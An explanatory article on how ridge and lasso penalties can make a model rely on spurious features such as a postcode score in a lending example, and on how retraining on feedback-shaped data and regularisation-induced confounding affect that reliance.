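# How regularisation can make a model rely on spurious features, and how feedback can strengthen them when the model is retrained

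## What are regularisation, spurious features and feedback-shaped data?

Regularisation is anything that makes a learning algorithm favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well or better. It is usually a penalty on the size of a model's weights, the numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. Practitioners add such penalties because they tend to improve predictions when data are limited. A spurious feature is, roughly, an input that is correlated with the outcome in the training data but does not determine it, and a penalty can shift weight onto such a feature. When an organisation acts on a model's predictions, its actions can change the people and events that the next model learns from, so a misplaced weight in one model may affect the data used to train the next.

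For example, a lender wants to predict which borrowers will default, and it knows two things about each applicant. The first is income stability, x_c, which determines whether people repay, apart from chance. The second is a score for the applicant's postcode, x_s, which has no effect on repayment and is correlated with income stability only because people with steady jobs tend to live near one another. The lender fits a model and charges a higher interest rate to anyone whose predicted risk is high. A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so the rates influence who defaults. In reality, events in a postcode can affect repayment, as when a flood pushes a whole neighbourhood into arrears, but this example assumes there are no such effects.

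### Least squares and the ridge penalty

Let y be a repayment score, high for borrowers who repay in full and low for those who default. A real default is a yes-or-no event, but a continuous score keeps the algebra short. The simplest model is linear and predicts w_c x_c + w_s x_s, with one weight for each feature. Least-squares fitting chooses the two weights that minimise the

average of (y − w_c x_c − w_s x_s)²

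over the loans in the training data. Suppose the lender rescales both features to have mean zero and variance one. Their correlation ρ is then the average of the product x_c x_s. It is 0 when the postcode score has no linear relation to income stability and 1 when the two scores always coincide. Suppose also that y equals x_c plus noise, the noise being the luck. The true weights are then 1 on income stability and 0 on postcode.

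With millions of loans, least squares recovers those weights almost exactly. With a few dozen, its estimates can be far off, and the errors grow as ρ rises. At ρ = 0.9, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give predictions with a mean squared difference of only 0.05 from the correct ones, which have variance 1, so a little noise is enough to move the fit from the correct weights to these. The variance of each estimated weight (how much it varies from one sample of loans to the next) is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), which at ρ = 0.9 is about 5.3 times its value for uncorrelated features. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe the same instability and note that least squares has no unique solution in the extreme case where there are more features than observations, as when a study has thousands of gene readings and far fewer patients.

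The ridge penalty, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced under that name in 1970, is the standard remedy. The learner now minimises the

average of (y − w_c x_c − w_s x_s)² + λ(w_c² + w_s²)

where λ, zero or larger, sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows the weights shrink towards zero. People who train neural networks know much the same device as weight decay.

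Shrunken weights are biased, meaning that their average over many samples of loans would still differ from the true weights. The lender accepts this bias because shrinking also reduces the variance, often by more than enough to compensate. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives a simulation with 100 observations and 54 features in which the unpenalised weights are "wild but unbiased", while a well-chosen penalty brings them much closer to their true values and improves the predictions. He notes that the gain is largest when there are many features per observation or the signal is weak compared with the noise.

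Hastie explains that ridge shrinks the weights of correlated features towards each other and gives two identical features identical weights, which matters a good deal for the lender. This shrinkage usually helps because it stops near-duplicates from taking huge weights of opposite sign. It is less clearly helpful when the two correlated features have true weights of 1 and 0.

The lender still has to pick λ, usually by cross-validation. It splits the loans into five or ten parts. For each candidate λ, it fits the model on all but one part, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. It then keeps the λ with the lowest average error. All the parts come from the same loan book, so postcode tracks income stability in the left-out loans just as it does in the rest. Cross-validation can therefore select a λ that leaves weight on postcode if that λ gives the lowest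 average error on this book.

### What makes a feature spurious

Researchers do not agree on what "spurious" means. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common definition, used in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to generalise to new data. Relevance to the task was a criterion in 36%, social or ethical harm in 28%, and whether a human would use the same cue in 18% (a paper could count in more than one category).

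A correlation can fit one of these ideas of "spurious" without fitting another. Bell and Wang give the example of the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and someone could use it to predict tides fairly well. Developers may also not want a model to use a stable correlation, such as the one between being a nurse and being a woman. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) emphasise instability, calling correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data distribution shifts. They attribute these correlations mostly to the way people assemble datasets, through selection bias, limited data and sampling noise.

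The sense of "spurious" that fits the lender example is close to the statistical one. A core feature determines the label (the outcome that the model has to predict), or at least keeps the same relation to it when the data distribution changes. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data only because of its link to the core feature or because of how the data were gathered. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) formalises the first case by requiring that the spurious feature add no information about the label once the core feature is known. Postcode meets this condition in the lender example. Bell and Wang recount a well-known example of the second case, in which a model for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise the metal token that radiology technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the X-ray image.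 The position of the token varied slightly between hospitals, as did the rate of disease.

Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious does not depend on whether using it causes harm. A model can use a spurious feature for years without hurting anybody, and a lender might have good reasons to ignore postcode even if postcode did determine repayment.

A model can have a spurious feature among its inputs without using it. Reliance is how much the model's output changes with the spurious feature when the core feature is either held fixed or replaced by an independent draw. In the lender's linear model, reliance with the core feature fixed is the weight w_s. Bombari and Mondelli use the independent draw, and illustrate it with a photograph of a boat on a blue background. They replace the boat with a truck and test whether the model's output still matches the label "boat". Their measure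 is the covariance between the original label and the output on the altered input. For the lender, this is w_s times ρ, which is zero if the model gives postcode no weight or if postcode is uncorrelated with income stability.

### Testing on different data

An ordinary test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, so relying on postcode may not reduce accuracy there and may even improve it. Out-of-distribution testing uses data in which the relation between the spurious and core features has changed. The lender would in effect run such a test if it opened a branch in a city where people with steady and unsteady incomes live on the same streets. There, ρ would be near zero, and any weight the model puts on postcode would add error to its predictions. In their test, Bombari and Mondelli draw the two features independently.

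Researchers often report a classifier's worst-group accuracy. They group the test cases by label and spurious feature, then take the accuracy of the group where it is lowest. In lending, that group would probably be people who repay reliably but live in a badly scored postcode. There may be few of them, so a lender's model can misclassify many of them and still have high average accuracy.

### When the model changes its own data

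Everything so far treats the data as given. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption, and they open with a bank whose high interest rates help to bring about the defaults it predicted. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome that it aims to predict. The lender's version of the cycle has four steps:

1. The lender trains a model on past loans.
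2. It deploys the model and sets each borrower's interest rate by the predicted risk.
3. Outcomes respond. Some borrowers who would have managed at a low rate default at a high one.
4. The lender trains a new model on the loans it has just made, deploys that, and the cycle starts over.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Retraining, or repeated risk minimisation, chooses the next weights θ_{t+1} to minimise the expected loss on D(θ_t), the data that the previous model induced. If the process settles, it reaches a fixed point, a model that best fits the data it induces, so retraining returns the same weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares fixed points to echo chambers, since the lender sees no reason to doubt the model in the data it collects there, even if some other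 model would have a smaller loss once deployed.

Performative feedback also makes "spurious" harder to define. Before any deployment, postcode has no effect on repayment. Once the lender sets rates partly by postcode, postcode affects repayment through the rate, so a later model that puts weight on it is in a sense describing the world correctly. "Spurious" therefore has to refer to the world as it was before the lender acted. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025) take this approach in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*. They retrain a ridge model on data that react to it, but evaluate it on the distribution with no model deployed. They also split the strength of the feedback into b, which is how far outcomes move towards what the deployed model predicts from the core feature, and c, which is the same for the spurious feature. The rest of the outcome, which does not depend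 on the deployed model, is the stable signal.

Either number can be negative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A prediction that a patient will die can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may withdraw treatment in response. A prediction of readmission can be self-negating if it prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well. A lender's prediction of high risk would also be self-negating if the lender responded with a gentler repayment schedule.

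Interest rates affect outcomes, but a lender's decisions can also change its data in other ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) groups feedback loops by the part of the decision process that the decision affects, and most of the groups have examples in lending. Feedback on features occurs when a borrower repays an approved loan and their credit score rises, or when an applicant opens several credit lines to look more creditworthy. Feedback on outcomes occurs when a high interest rate makes default more likely. Feedback on which cases the lender observes occurs because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them; a group that is constantly refused may also stop applying. Another kind of feedback requires no reaction from borrowers. A lender that wants to include refused applicants in its training data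 may fill in their missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, and the next model is then trained on those predictions as if they were real outcomes.

These routes differ in whether they change the relation between features and repayment. If deployment changes only who applies or what their features look like, that relation can stay the same. Fybish and Susnjak call this covariate shift. Feedback on outcomes changes the relation, which they call concept shift, and self-written labels change it in the training data. These last two routes are the most direct ways for a model's weight on postcode to produce training data that support it.

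Feedback can make a bias worse or reduce it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends an item to 1,000 users from two groups. In one version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger; the second group fell from 504 users to 89. In another, the platform started out underestimating the second group's interest, but click data gradually corrected almost all of the error. These are toy simulations whose results follow from assumptions about how users behave, but they are enough to show that a feedback loop need not amplify the bias it starts with.

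That leaves two claims to examine. The first is that a penalty creates reliance on a spurious feature. For example, a lender with ample data would base its charges partly on postcode if it fitted its model with a ridge penalty, but not if it fitted the model without one. Bombari and Mondelli argue for this claim and derive the amount of reliance for linear regression on Gaussian data. The second claim is that feedback increases this reliance with each round of retraining. Cyffers and colleagues write that regularisation may encourage reliance on spurious features, "especially when such features are reinforced by performativity", but they offer this as a motive for their study, not as a result.

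## Why does a ridge penalty put weight on a spurious feature?

Suppose the lender has so many loans that sampling error is negligible. The repayment score y still equals x_c plus noise, and the two features still have variance one and correlation ρ. Without a penalty, least squares gives income stability a weight of 1 and postcode a weight of 0. Adding a ridge penalty raises the best weight on postcode above zero, even though the loans and borrowers are the same.

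### The weights for two features

The lender minimises the average squared error plus λ(w_c² + w_s²). Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations:

(1 + λ) w_c + ρ w_s = 1

ρ w_c + (1 + λ) w_s = ρ

The right-hand sides are the covariances of the two features with y. Postcode has covariance ρ with repayment only because it has correlation ρ with income stability. The solution is

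w_c = (1 + λ − ρ²) / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

w_s = ρλ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

The weight on postcode is zero if either λ or ρ is zero, and positive if both are positive. For ρ = 0.9 the weights are:

| λ | w_c | w_s | w_s / w_c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

The penalty squares each weight, so one large weight adds more to it than two small ones with the same total. Weights of 1 and 0 have a sum of squares of 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have a sum of squares of 0.5. If the two scores were identical, splitting the weight equally would leave every prediction unchanged and halve the penalty. At ρ = 0.9, the split changes the predictions only slightly.

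Some weight on postcode lowers the penalised loss however small λ is. If we start from the correct weights and shrink w_c slightly below 1, the penalty falls in proportion to the cut, but the squared error rises only with the square of the cut, so a small enough cut lowers the total. The predictions then fall short by (1 − w_c)x_c, which is correlated with postcode. A small positive weight b on postcode therefore reduces the squared error by about 2ρ(1 − w_c)b and adds only λb² to the penalty, so a small enough b lowers the total further.

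At λ = 0.1, the best model that uses income stability alone gives it a weight of 0.909, and its penalised loss is 0.091 above the noise. The best model that uses both features reduces this excess to 0.073, because its smaller penalty (0.058 against 0.083) more than offsets its larger squared error (0.015 against 0.008).

Hastie describes ridge in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary, and notes that it shrinks the smallest components most. The lender's two components are the sum of the scores and their difference. Scaled to unit length, they have variances of 1 + ρ = 1.9 and 1 − ρ = 0.1. The correct prediction, x_c, is half the sum plus half the difference:

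x_c = ½(x_c + x_s) + ½(x_c − x_s)

Ridge multiplies each part by variance/(variance + λ). At λ = 0.1 these factors are 0.95 for the sum and 0.5 for the difference, which gives 0.725 x_c + 0.225 x_s, as in the table. The difference between the scores distinguishes a steady earner in a badly scored postcode from an unsteady earner in a good one. Few borrowers are in either position, so getting them wrong adds little to the average error, and the penalty halves the part of the prediction that separates them.

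### What happens as the penalty grows

The weight on postcode does not keep rising with λ. It peaks at λ = √(1 − ρ²) and then falls, because a large enough penalty shrinks every weight towards zero. For ρ = 0.9 the peak is 0.31, at λ = 0.44. At ρ = 0.99 it is higher, at 0.43, and comes much sooner, at λ = 0.14. (The weight on income stability at the peak is exactly one half, whatever ρ is.)

The ratio of the two weights behaves differently. It is

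w_s / w_c = ρλ / (1 − ρ² + λ)

which increases with λ all the way and approaches ρ. So beyond the peak the model gives postcode less weight in absolute terms and more weight relative to income stability.

Which of these matters depends on what the lender does with the score. Suppose it approves every applicant whose predicted score is above the average, which is zero here. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so the ratio of the weights determines who gets a loan. For example, the lender refuses an applicant whose income stability is one standard deviation above average if their postcode score is more than w_c/w_s standard deviations below average. That threshold is 3.2 at λ = 0.1 and 1.3 at λ = 1, and it approaches 1.1 as the penalty grows. The ratio also determines the order in which the model ranks applicants.

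If the lender instead sets interest rates in proportion to the raw score, the size of w_s itself matters, and a very large penalty gives everybody nearly the same rate. In practice, the lender would probably notice that its scores were too close together and rescale them to a sensible range, which would undo the common shrinkage and leave the ratio unchanged.

The limit is ρ because, as λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to each input's covariance with the target, and for the lender those covariances are 1 and ρ. A heavily penalised model therefore weights each feature by how well it would predict repayment by itself, ignoring the overlap between the two. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) describe this property in *Pretty Linear Liars*, a study of linear probes, which are linear models fitted to a neural network's internal activations. They mention it in defence of ridge, because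 an input with high variance but no covariance with the target gets no weight. Postcode does covary with repayment, so this property doesn't stop the model from giving it weight.

### Large-scale features are cheap to use

So far both features have had variance one. Suppose the lender instead records the postcode score on a scale three times as large, so that its standard deviation is 3. The score still carries the same information and has the same correlation with income stability. At ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, both weights are now about 0.21. A rise of one standard deviation in the postcode score is three units, so it moves the prediction by 0.64, up from 0.28 before the rescaling. A rise of one standard deviation in income stability moves it by 0.21, down from 0.37.

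A feature with three times the scale needs a third of the weight to have a given effect on the prediction, so the penalty on that effect is a ninth as large. The lender has in effect applied a penalty of λ to income stability and λ/9 to postcode. If income stability has three times the scale instead, its contribution at λ = 1 is 0.84 and postcode's is 0.07.

Statisticians have a standard remedy for accidents of measurement. As the review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) explains, they scale the variables to variance one before fitting, so that the penalty does not depend on the units. (The review adds that ridge changes the weights of highly correlated variables most, and gives as an example two variables with correlation 0.90.)

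Scaling each column does not fully solve the problem, because a feature can be spread over several columns. Suppose nine of the lender's columns contain the same postcode score, each with variance one. To give postcode a total weight of W, the model can put W/9 on each column, which makes the sum of squares W²/9 instead of the W² for a single column. Tripling the scale of a single column would reduce the penalty by the same amount. Real lending data would contain near-copies, such as average house price, average rent and the local rate of arrears, but the effect is similar. In an image, the background colour may be present in hundreds of pixels.

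Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the same effect for classifiers that use the logistic loss. When they rescale each direction in the data to have variance one, the ridge penalty on a direction becomes its squared weight divided by its original variance, so the same weight is penalised more in a low-variance direction. To correct this, they whiten the data before fitting, which removes the correlations between inputs and gives them equal variance.

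In the lender's example, whitening makes ridge shrink the sum and the difference of the two scores by the same factor, so the weights become 1/(1 + λ) on income stability and 0 on postcode. The penalty therefore shifts weight onto postcode only when some directions have more variance than others, and any correlation between two standardised features creates such directions. But the lender would have to know the covariance of its features to whiten them. Holstege and colleagues warn that when there are many features relative to the number of examples, whitening can greatly inflate directions that carry little information, and they use an adjusted estimate of the covariance to limit this.

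### Many features and limited data

Bombari and Mondelli calculate how much ridge regression relies on spurious features when the number of inputs is comparable to the number of training examples, n. Their model has d core inputs and d spurious ones, all Gaussian, with covariance matrix Σ. The label y is a weighted sum of the core inputs plus noise of variance σ². The vector of true weights, θ*, has norm one and is zero on every spurious input.

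Their measure of reliance, C, is the covariance between the original label and the model's output after its core inputs are replaced with independently drawn ones. For the lender, C equals ρw_s. At ρ = 0.9, C is 0.20 for λ = 0.1 and 0.25 for λ = 1.

Without a penalty, the expected value of C over the label noise is zero, provided the data determine a unique least-squares fit (Bombari and Mondelli, Proposition 4.1). This is because the least-squares weights equal θ*, which puts no weight on the spurious inputs, plus a term proportional to the label noise, which averages to zero. A particular fit can still rely on the spurious inputs by chance, with C positive or negative, as in the earlier example with a weight of −0.5 on postcode. The proposition also shows that C itself approaches zero when d is large and n grows faster than d.

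This argument fails with a penalty, because the weights no longer equal the true weights plus noise. Bandeira and colleagues give the ridge solution for a data matrix X as (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. They add the penalty to the sum of squared errors. If the penalty is added to the average instead, as it is for the lender, the solution approaches (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ* as the amount of data grows. For two features, this gives the formulas for w_c and w_s above.

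Theorem 1 of Bombari and Mondelli shows that limited data have the effect of replacing λ with a larger number, τ. When d and n are large and of similar size, C is close to

C(λ) ≈ θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P_s Σ θ*

Here P_s is the matrix that keeps the spurious inputs and sets the core inputs to zero, and τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) × trace of (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ

The trace is positive, so τ is larger than λ, though the two coincide when data is abundant. With 400 independent pairs of features, each with ρ = 0.9 like the lender's pair, and 2,000 training examples, a penalty of λ = 0.1 corresponds to τ = 0.137. The shortage of data here increases the reliance that the penalty creates, raising C from 0.20 to 0.23.

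According to the theorem, the probability that C differs from the formula by t or more is at most K d exp(−d t⁴/K), where K is an unspecified constant. The fourth power makes this bound weak at moderate d. With K = 1, d = 400 and t = 0.1, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing, and evidence for the formula at that size has to come from simulations. The proof also assumes that no direction in the data has vanishingly small variance, which excludes exact duplicate features. The assumption that the data are Gaussian matters less, because it can be relaxed under some technical conditions.

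### What limits the reliance

The formula for C is hard to read, so Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper bounds on the size of C from it.

One bound on the model's reliance on the spurious inputs is the strength of their covariance with the core inputs, measured by the largest singular value of that block of Σ. In the lender example, this value is ρ. If postcode were uncorrelated with income stability, no ridge penalty could make the model rely on postcode.

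Another bound is the square of the largest eigenvalue of Σ, divided by τ. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances of the principal components, and the lender's largest is 1.9. This bound goes to zero as λ grows, because a very large penalty shrinks the model's output almost to zero.

The remaining bound covers small penalties and is the most informative. Let V be the largest variance of the spurious inputs in any direction, and let S be the smallest variance that they have in any direction once the core inputs are known. If S is small, the core inputs nearly determine some part of the spurious ones. When the core inputs and the noise-free label have variance one, the bound is

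|C| ≤ τ (V − S) / S

In general, the right-hand side also has a factor of √((Var(y) − σ²)/m), where m is the smallest variance of the core inputs in any direction. If there are more examples than inputs, the bound goes to zero as λ does, which agrees with Proposition 4.1. The bound is looser when the correlation is high, which makes S small, or when V is large. Bombari and Mondelli interpret a large V as simplicity. A blue background is simple in this sense because its pixels vary together, so most of their variance lies in a few directions.

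These bounds show whether each factor raises or lowers C, but they are poor estimates of its value. With ample data and ρ = 0.9, the lender's C is 0.20 at λ = 0.1, and the tightest bound is 0.43. At λ = 1, C is 0.25 and the tightest bound is 0.9, over three times as large.

The last bound also does not fully capture the effect of scale. For a single spurious feature, (V − S)/S equals ρ²/(1 − ρ²) whatever units the lender uses. This is accurate at very small penalties, where postcode's contribution is close to ρλ/(1 − ρ²) on any scale. At first, only the penalty on income stability shifts weight to postcode. The penalty on postcode's own weight, which is smaller for the same contribution if postcode has a larger scale, matters only once that weight is substantial. At λ = 1, tripling the scale of postcode raises C from 0.25 to 0.57.

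### Simulations and image data

Bombari and Mondelli tested the theory on synthetic Gaussian data with d = 400. As λ increased from near zero, C rose from about zero to a peak at a λ of roughly 1 and then fell. They also prove that when the core inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, C increases at least until τ reaches √S. For the lender with ample data, this threshold is √(1 − ρ²), the peak found above. With their default S of 0.5 and 2,000 examples, the formula gives a peak at about λ = 0.57, the same order of magnitude as the peak they report.

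The next dataset, binary Color-MNIST, consists of handwritten zeros and ones, coloured so that most zeros are blue and most ones are red. The digit is the core feature and the colour is the spurious one. As λ increased, C again rose and then fell, peaking near λ = 10. This is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on Gaussian data. The height of the curve is hard to compare with the theory because the paper is inconsistent about the correlation between colour and digit. A figure caption implies 0.97 and the appendix implies 0.87.

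To test the role of simplicity, they increased V, the largest variance of the spurious inputs, in the Gaussian data while keeping S fixed, and C increased. This does not isolate simplicity, because with S fixed, a larger V also means that the core inputs account for a larger share of the spurious variance. In their design, raising V from 2 to 10 would raise the correlation between the relevant core and spurious inputs from 0.87 to 0.97.

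An experiment on photographs has a similar weakness. The researchers took 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and treated the central square of 22 by 22 pixels as the core feature and the surroundings as spurious. The more random noise they added to the surroundings, the smaller C became, as the theory predicts for a less simple background. But noise also makes the background less predictive of the object, and that alone should reduce reliance on it. The two-feature example is cleaner evidence that scale matters, because its correlation stays at 0.9.

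C is a covariance, so it can fall at large λ simply because the model's whole output shrinks. Dividing by the standard deviation of the output removes this effect. For the lender, the correlation between the noise-free label and the output after the swap is 0.27 at λ = 0.1 and 0.54 at λ = 1, and it keeps rising towards 0.60 as λ grows. Color-MNIST is a classification task, and a classifier's decisions do not depend on the overall size of its output. A smaller C past the peak near λ = 10 therefore need not mean that colour had less influence on the model's choice of digit.

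Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data, the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies on the rising part of the curve, so that part matters more in practice. They also found that a neural network could rely substantially on the spurious feature even when the penalty was almost zero, which ordinary linear regression does not predict.

### Regularisation-induced confounding

Statisticians who estimate treatment effects had already found the same problem. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, call it regularisation-induced confounding. A confounder is a variable that influences both who gets a treatment and what happens to them. If sicker patients are more likely to get a drug, the drug can look harmful unless the analysis adjusts for how sick they were. The usual adjustment is to include the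 confounder in the regression as a control, but Hahn and colleagues show that penalising the weights on the controls partly undoes this. When the penalty shrinks the confounder's weight, the estimated treatment effect includes some of the confounder's effect on the outcome.

In lending, an economist might want to know whether living in a badly scored postcode itself lowers repayment. Postcode is now the treatment, income stability is the confounder, and the true effect of postcode is zero. The economist wants an unbiased estimate of this effect and so applies the penalty only to income stability. The weights become

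w_c = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + λ)

w_s = ρλ / (1 − ρ² + λ)

At ρ = 0.9, the estimated effect of postcode is 0.31 for λ = 0.1 and 0.76 for λ = 1. The formula is the same as the one for the ratio w_s/w_c when the penalty covers both features. Leaving postcode out of the penalty therefore makes the leak worse. As λ grows, the estimate rises without peaking towards 0.9, the value the economist would have found by ignoring income stability.

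Hahn and colleagues give a general formula for the bias with any number of controls. It depends on the controls' true effects and on how closely each control is related to the treatment, and it does not depend on the treatment's true effect. A treatment that does nothing can therefore appear to have a large effect. (They print the formula with a minus sign. Both the algebra and their first simulation indicate that it should be a plus.)

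That simulation used 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each. The treatment had a true effect of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.7 with one of the controls, which also had an effect of 0.1. Ordinary least squares had an average bias of 0.001, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time. The regularised regression had an average bias of 0.048, about half the size of the effect, and its intervals contained the true effect only 35% of the time. Its intervals were also less than half as wide as those from least squares, which would have made an analyst more confident in the more biased estimate. The regularisation was a Bayesian prior that shrinks small weights strongly, but the paper reports that ridge priors led to the same basic conclusions.

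The bias grew with the strength of the confounding. In a simulation with 100 observations and 30 controls, the controls accounted for between 10% and 90% of the treatment's variance. At 10%, the regularised estimate had a bias of −0.01, and its intervals contained the true effect 90% of the time. At 90%, the bias was −0.45, against a true effect of about 0.71, and the intervals contained the true effect 23% of the time. The bias was negative because the controls' weights in this simulation tended to have the opposite sign to the treatment's, so this kind of bias can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

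Regularisation did not always increase the total error. With 50 observations, a noisy outcome and the strongest confounding, the mean squared error of the regularised estimate was 0.41, compared with 0.49 for least squares. The regularised estimate had a large bias, but the least-squares estimate varied so much between samples that it was less accurate overall.

Hahn and colleagues also reanalysed the data behind the claim by the economists John Donohue and Steven Levitt that legal abortion reduced crime in the United States. With the original 66 controls, least squares put the effect on violent crime between −0.17 and −0.09. The regularised regression put it between 0.08 and 0.30, reversing the sign. A penalty on the controls can therefore change the conclusion of a real study, though this example cannot show which estimate is more accurate, because nobody knows the true effect.

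Their solution is to regress the treatment on the controls and then use only the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict. For the economist, this means replacing x_s with x_s − ρx_c. The new variable is uncorrelated with income stability, so shrinking the weight on income stability shifts no weight onto the new variable, and the new variable's estimated effect is zero at every λ. The lender could do the same if it already suspected that postcode was spurious. But someone training a model on thousands of inputs usually doesn't know which ones are spurious, whereas an analyst estimating a treatment effect knows which variable is the treatment.

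Later work described the same problem outside linear regression. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) describes it in models that average many decision trees, and warns that a careless prior can cause extreme bias even if the analyst has measured every confounder and chosen the correct model. The danger is greatest when confounding is strong and the treatment effect is modest. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) highlights variables that strongly predict who gets the treatment but only weakly affect the outcome. A strong penalty can shrink such a variable's weight almost to zero, and the estimated treatment effect then includes the variable's effect.

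## Do other penalties have the same effect?

A ridge penalty shrinks the weight on income stability, and it penalises two small weights less than one large weight with the same total. Together, these properties move weight onto postcode. Other regularisers also shrink or limit the model, but not all of them favour spreading weight across correlated features, and some do not move weight onto postcode.

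### Lasso

The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, penalises absolute weights instead of squared ones. The lender now minimises the

average of (y − w_c x_c − w_s x_s)² + λ(|w_c| + |w_s|)

Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same penalty as weights of 1 and 0, so splitting the weight doesn't reduce the penalty. If both features have variance one, the solution is w_c = 1 − λ/2 and w_s = 0 for every λ up to 2, and both weights are zero for larger λ. The lender's predictions shrink as λ increases, but they never depend on postcode.

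This is because lasso gives a feature zero weight unless its covariance with the model's remaining error exceeds λ/2. Lasso shrinks w_c by λ/2, which leaves an error of (λ/2)x_c plus noise. This error's covariance with postcode is ρλ/2, which is below the threshold whenever ρ is below 1. Recording the same postcode score in nine columns doesn't change this, because nine weights of W/9 have the same total penalty as one weight of W.

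The scale of the postcode score still matters. If its standard deviation is s, its covariance with the error is ρsλ/2, so it gets weight when ρs is greater than 1. With ρ = 0.9 and s = 3, ρs is 2.7. At λ = 0.1, a rise of one standard deviation in the postcode score then moves the prediction by 0.15, and the weight on income stability is 0.82. The model uses postcode alone from λ = 0.54 until both weights reach zero at λ = 5.4. Scaling both features to variance one keeps the weight on postcode at zero.

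### The irrepresentable condition

With several core features, the lasso can select a spurious one even if every feature has variance one. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give the condition that decides whether it does. Let C₁₁ be the covariance matrix of the core features, C₂₁ the covariances between the other features and the core ones, and sign(β₁) the signs of the true core weights. The irrepresentable condition is

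|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

for every feature outside the true model. To check it for postcode, the lender would regress postcode on the core features, give each coefficient a plus or minus according to whether that core feature raises or lowers repayment, and add them up. The total has to lie between −1 and 1. With one core feature and standardised inputs, the total is just ρ, so the condition holds.

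Suppose instead that repayment depends on income stability (x₁) and savings (x₂), which are uncorrelated and each have a true weight of 1. Postcode has a correlation of 0.6 with each, so the correlations sum to 1.2 and the condition fails. Shrinking both core weights by λ/2 leaves an error of (λ/2)(x₁ + x₂), whose covariance with postcode is 0.6λ. This is more than λ/2, so postcode enters the model however small λ is. At λ = 0.1, postcode has a weight of 0.04 and each core feature has 0.93. At λ = 1, postcode has 0.36, compared with 0.29 for each core feature. Between λ = 1.4 and λ = 2.4, postcode is the only feature left in the model.

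Whether the lasso can exclude postcode depends on the signs of the core features' weights as well as the correlations. If we replace savings with existing debt, which lowers repayment, and keep the correlation with postcode at 0.6, the total is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the lasso can exclude postcode. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar pair of cases with 1,000 observations and an irrelevant feature built from two core ones. When the core features' true weights were 2 and 3, the total was 4/3, and the lasso picked the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it. When the weights were −2 and 3, the total was zero, and the lasso excluded the irrelevant feature at a suitable λ.

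Zhao and Yu prove that, with a fixed number of features, the probability that the lasso gives every weight the right sign (including zero) approaches 1 as data accumulate if the condition holds and λ changes with the sample size at a suitable rate. If the condition fails, then, apart from a technicality, that probability stays below 1 in the limit, even if the analyst picks the best λ after seeing the data.

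How often the condition holds depends mostly on the number of core features, q. It is guaranteed to hold if all correlations are below 1/(2q − 1), which is a third for two core features and about 0.05 for ten. Zhao and Yu drew random covariance matrices for 32 features and found that 83% met the condition with 4 core features, but 1.3% did with 16. Real features are not random draws of this kind, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

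When the condition fails, the weight on a spurious feature isn't exactly zero, but it can still be small. In the example with savings, postcode's weight is about 0.36λ for small penalties, so it goes to zero as λ does. A ridge penalty of 0.1 on the same three features gives each core feature a weight of 0.78 and postcode a weight of 0.24. A lasso penalty that shrinks the core weights by the same amount gives postcode a weight of 0.11, less than half as much as ridge does.

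According to Zhao and Yu, the failures occur because the lasso shrinks the core weights too much, and correlated features enter the model to compensate. They suggest shrinking large weights less, as a penalty on the number of nonzero weights would. With few features and plenty of data, an analyst can also fit least squares and set the small weights to zero.

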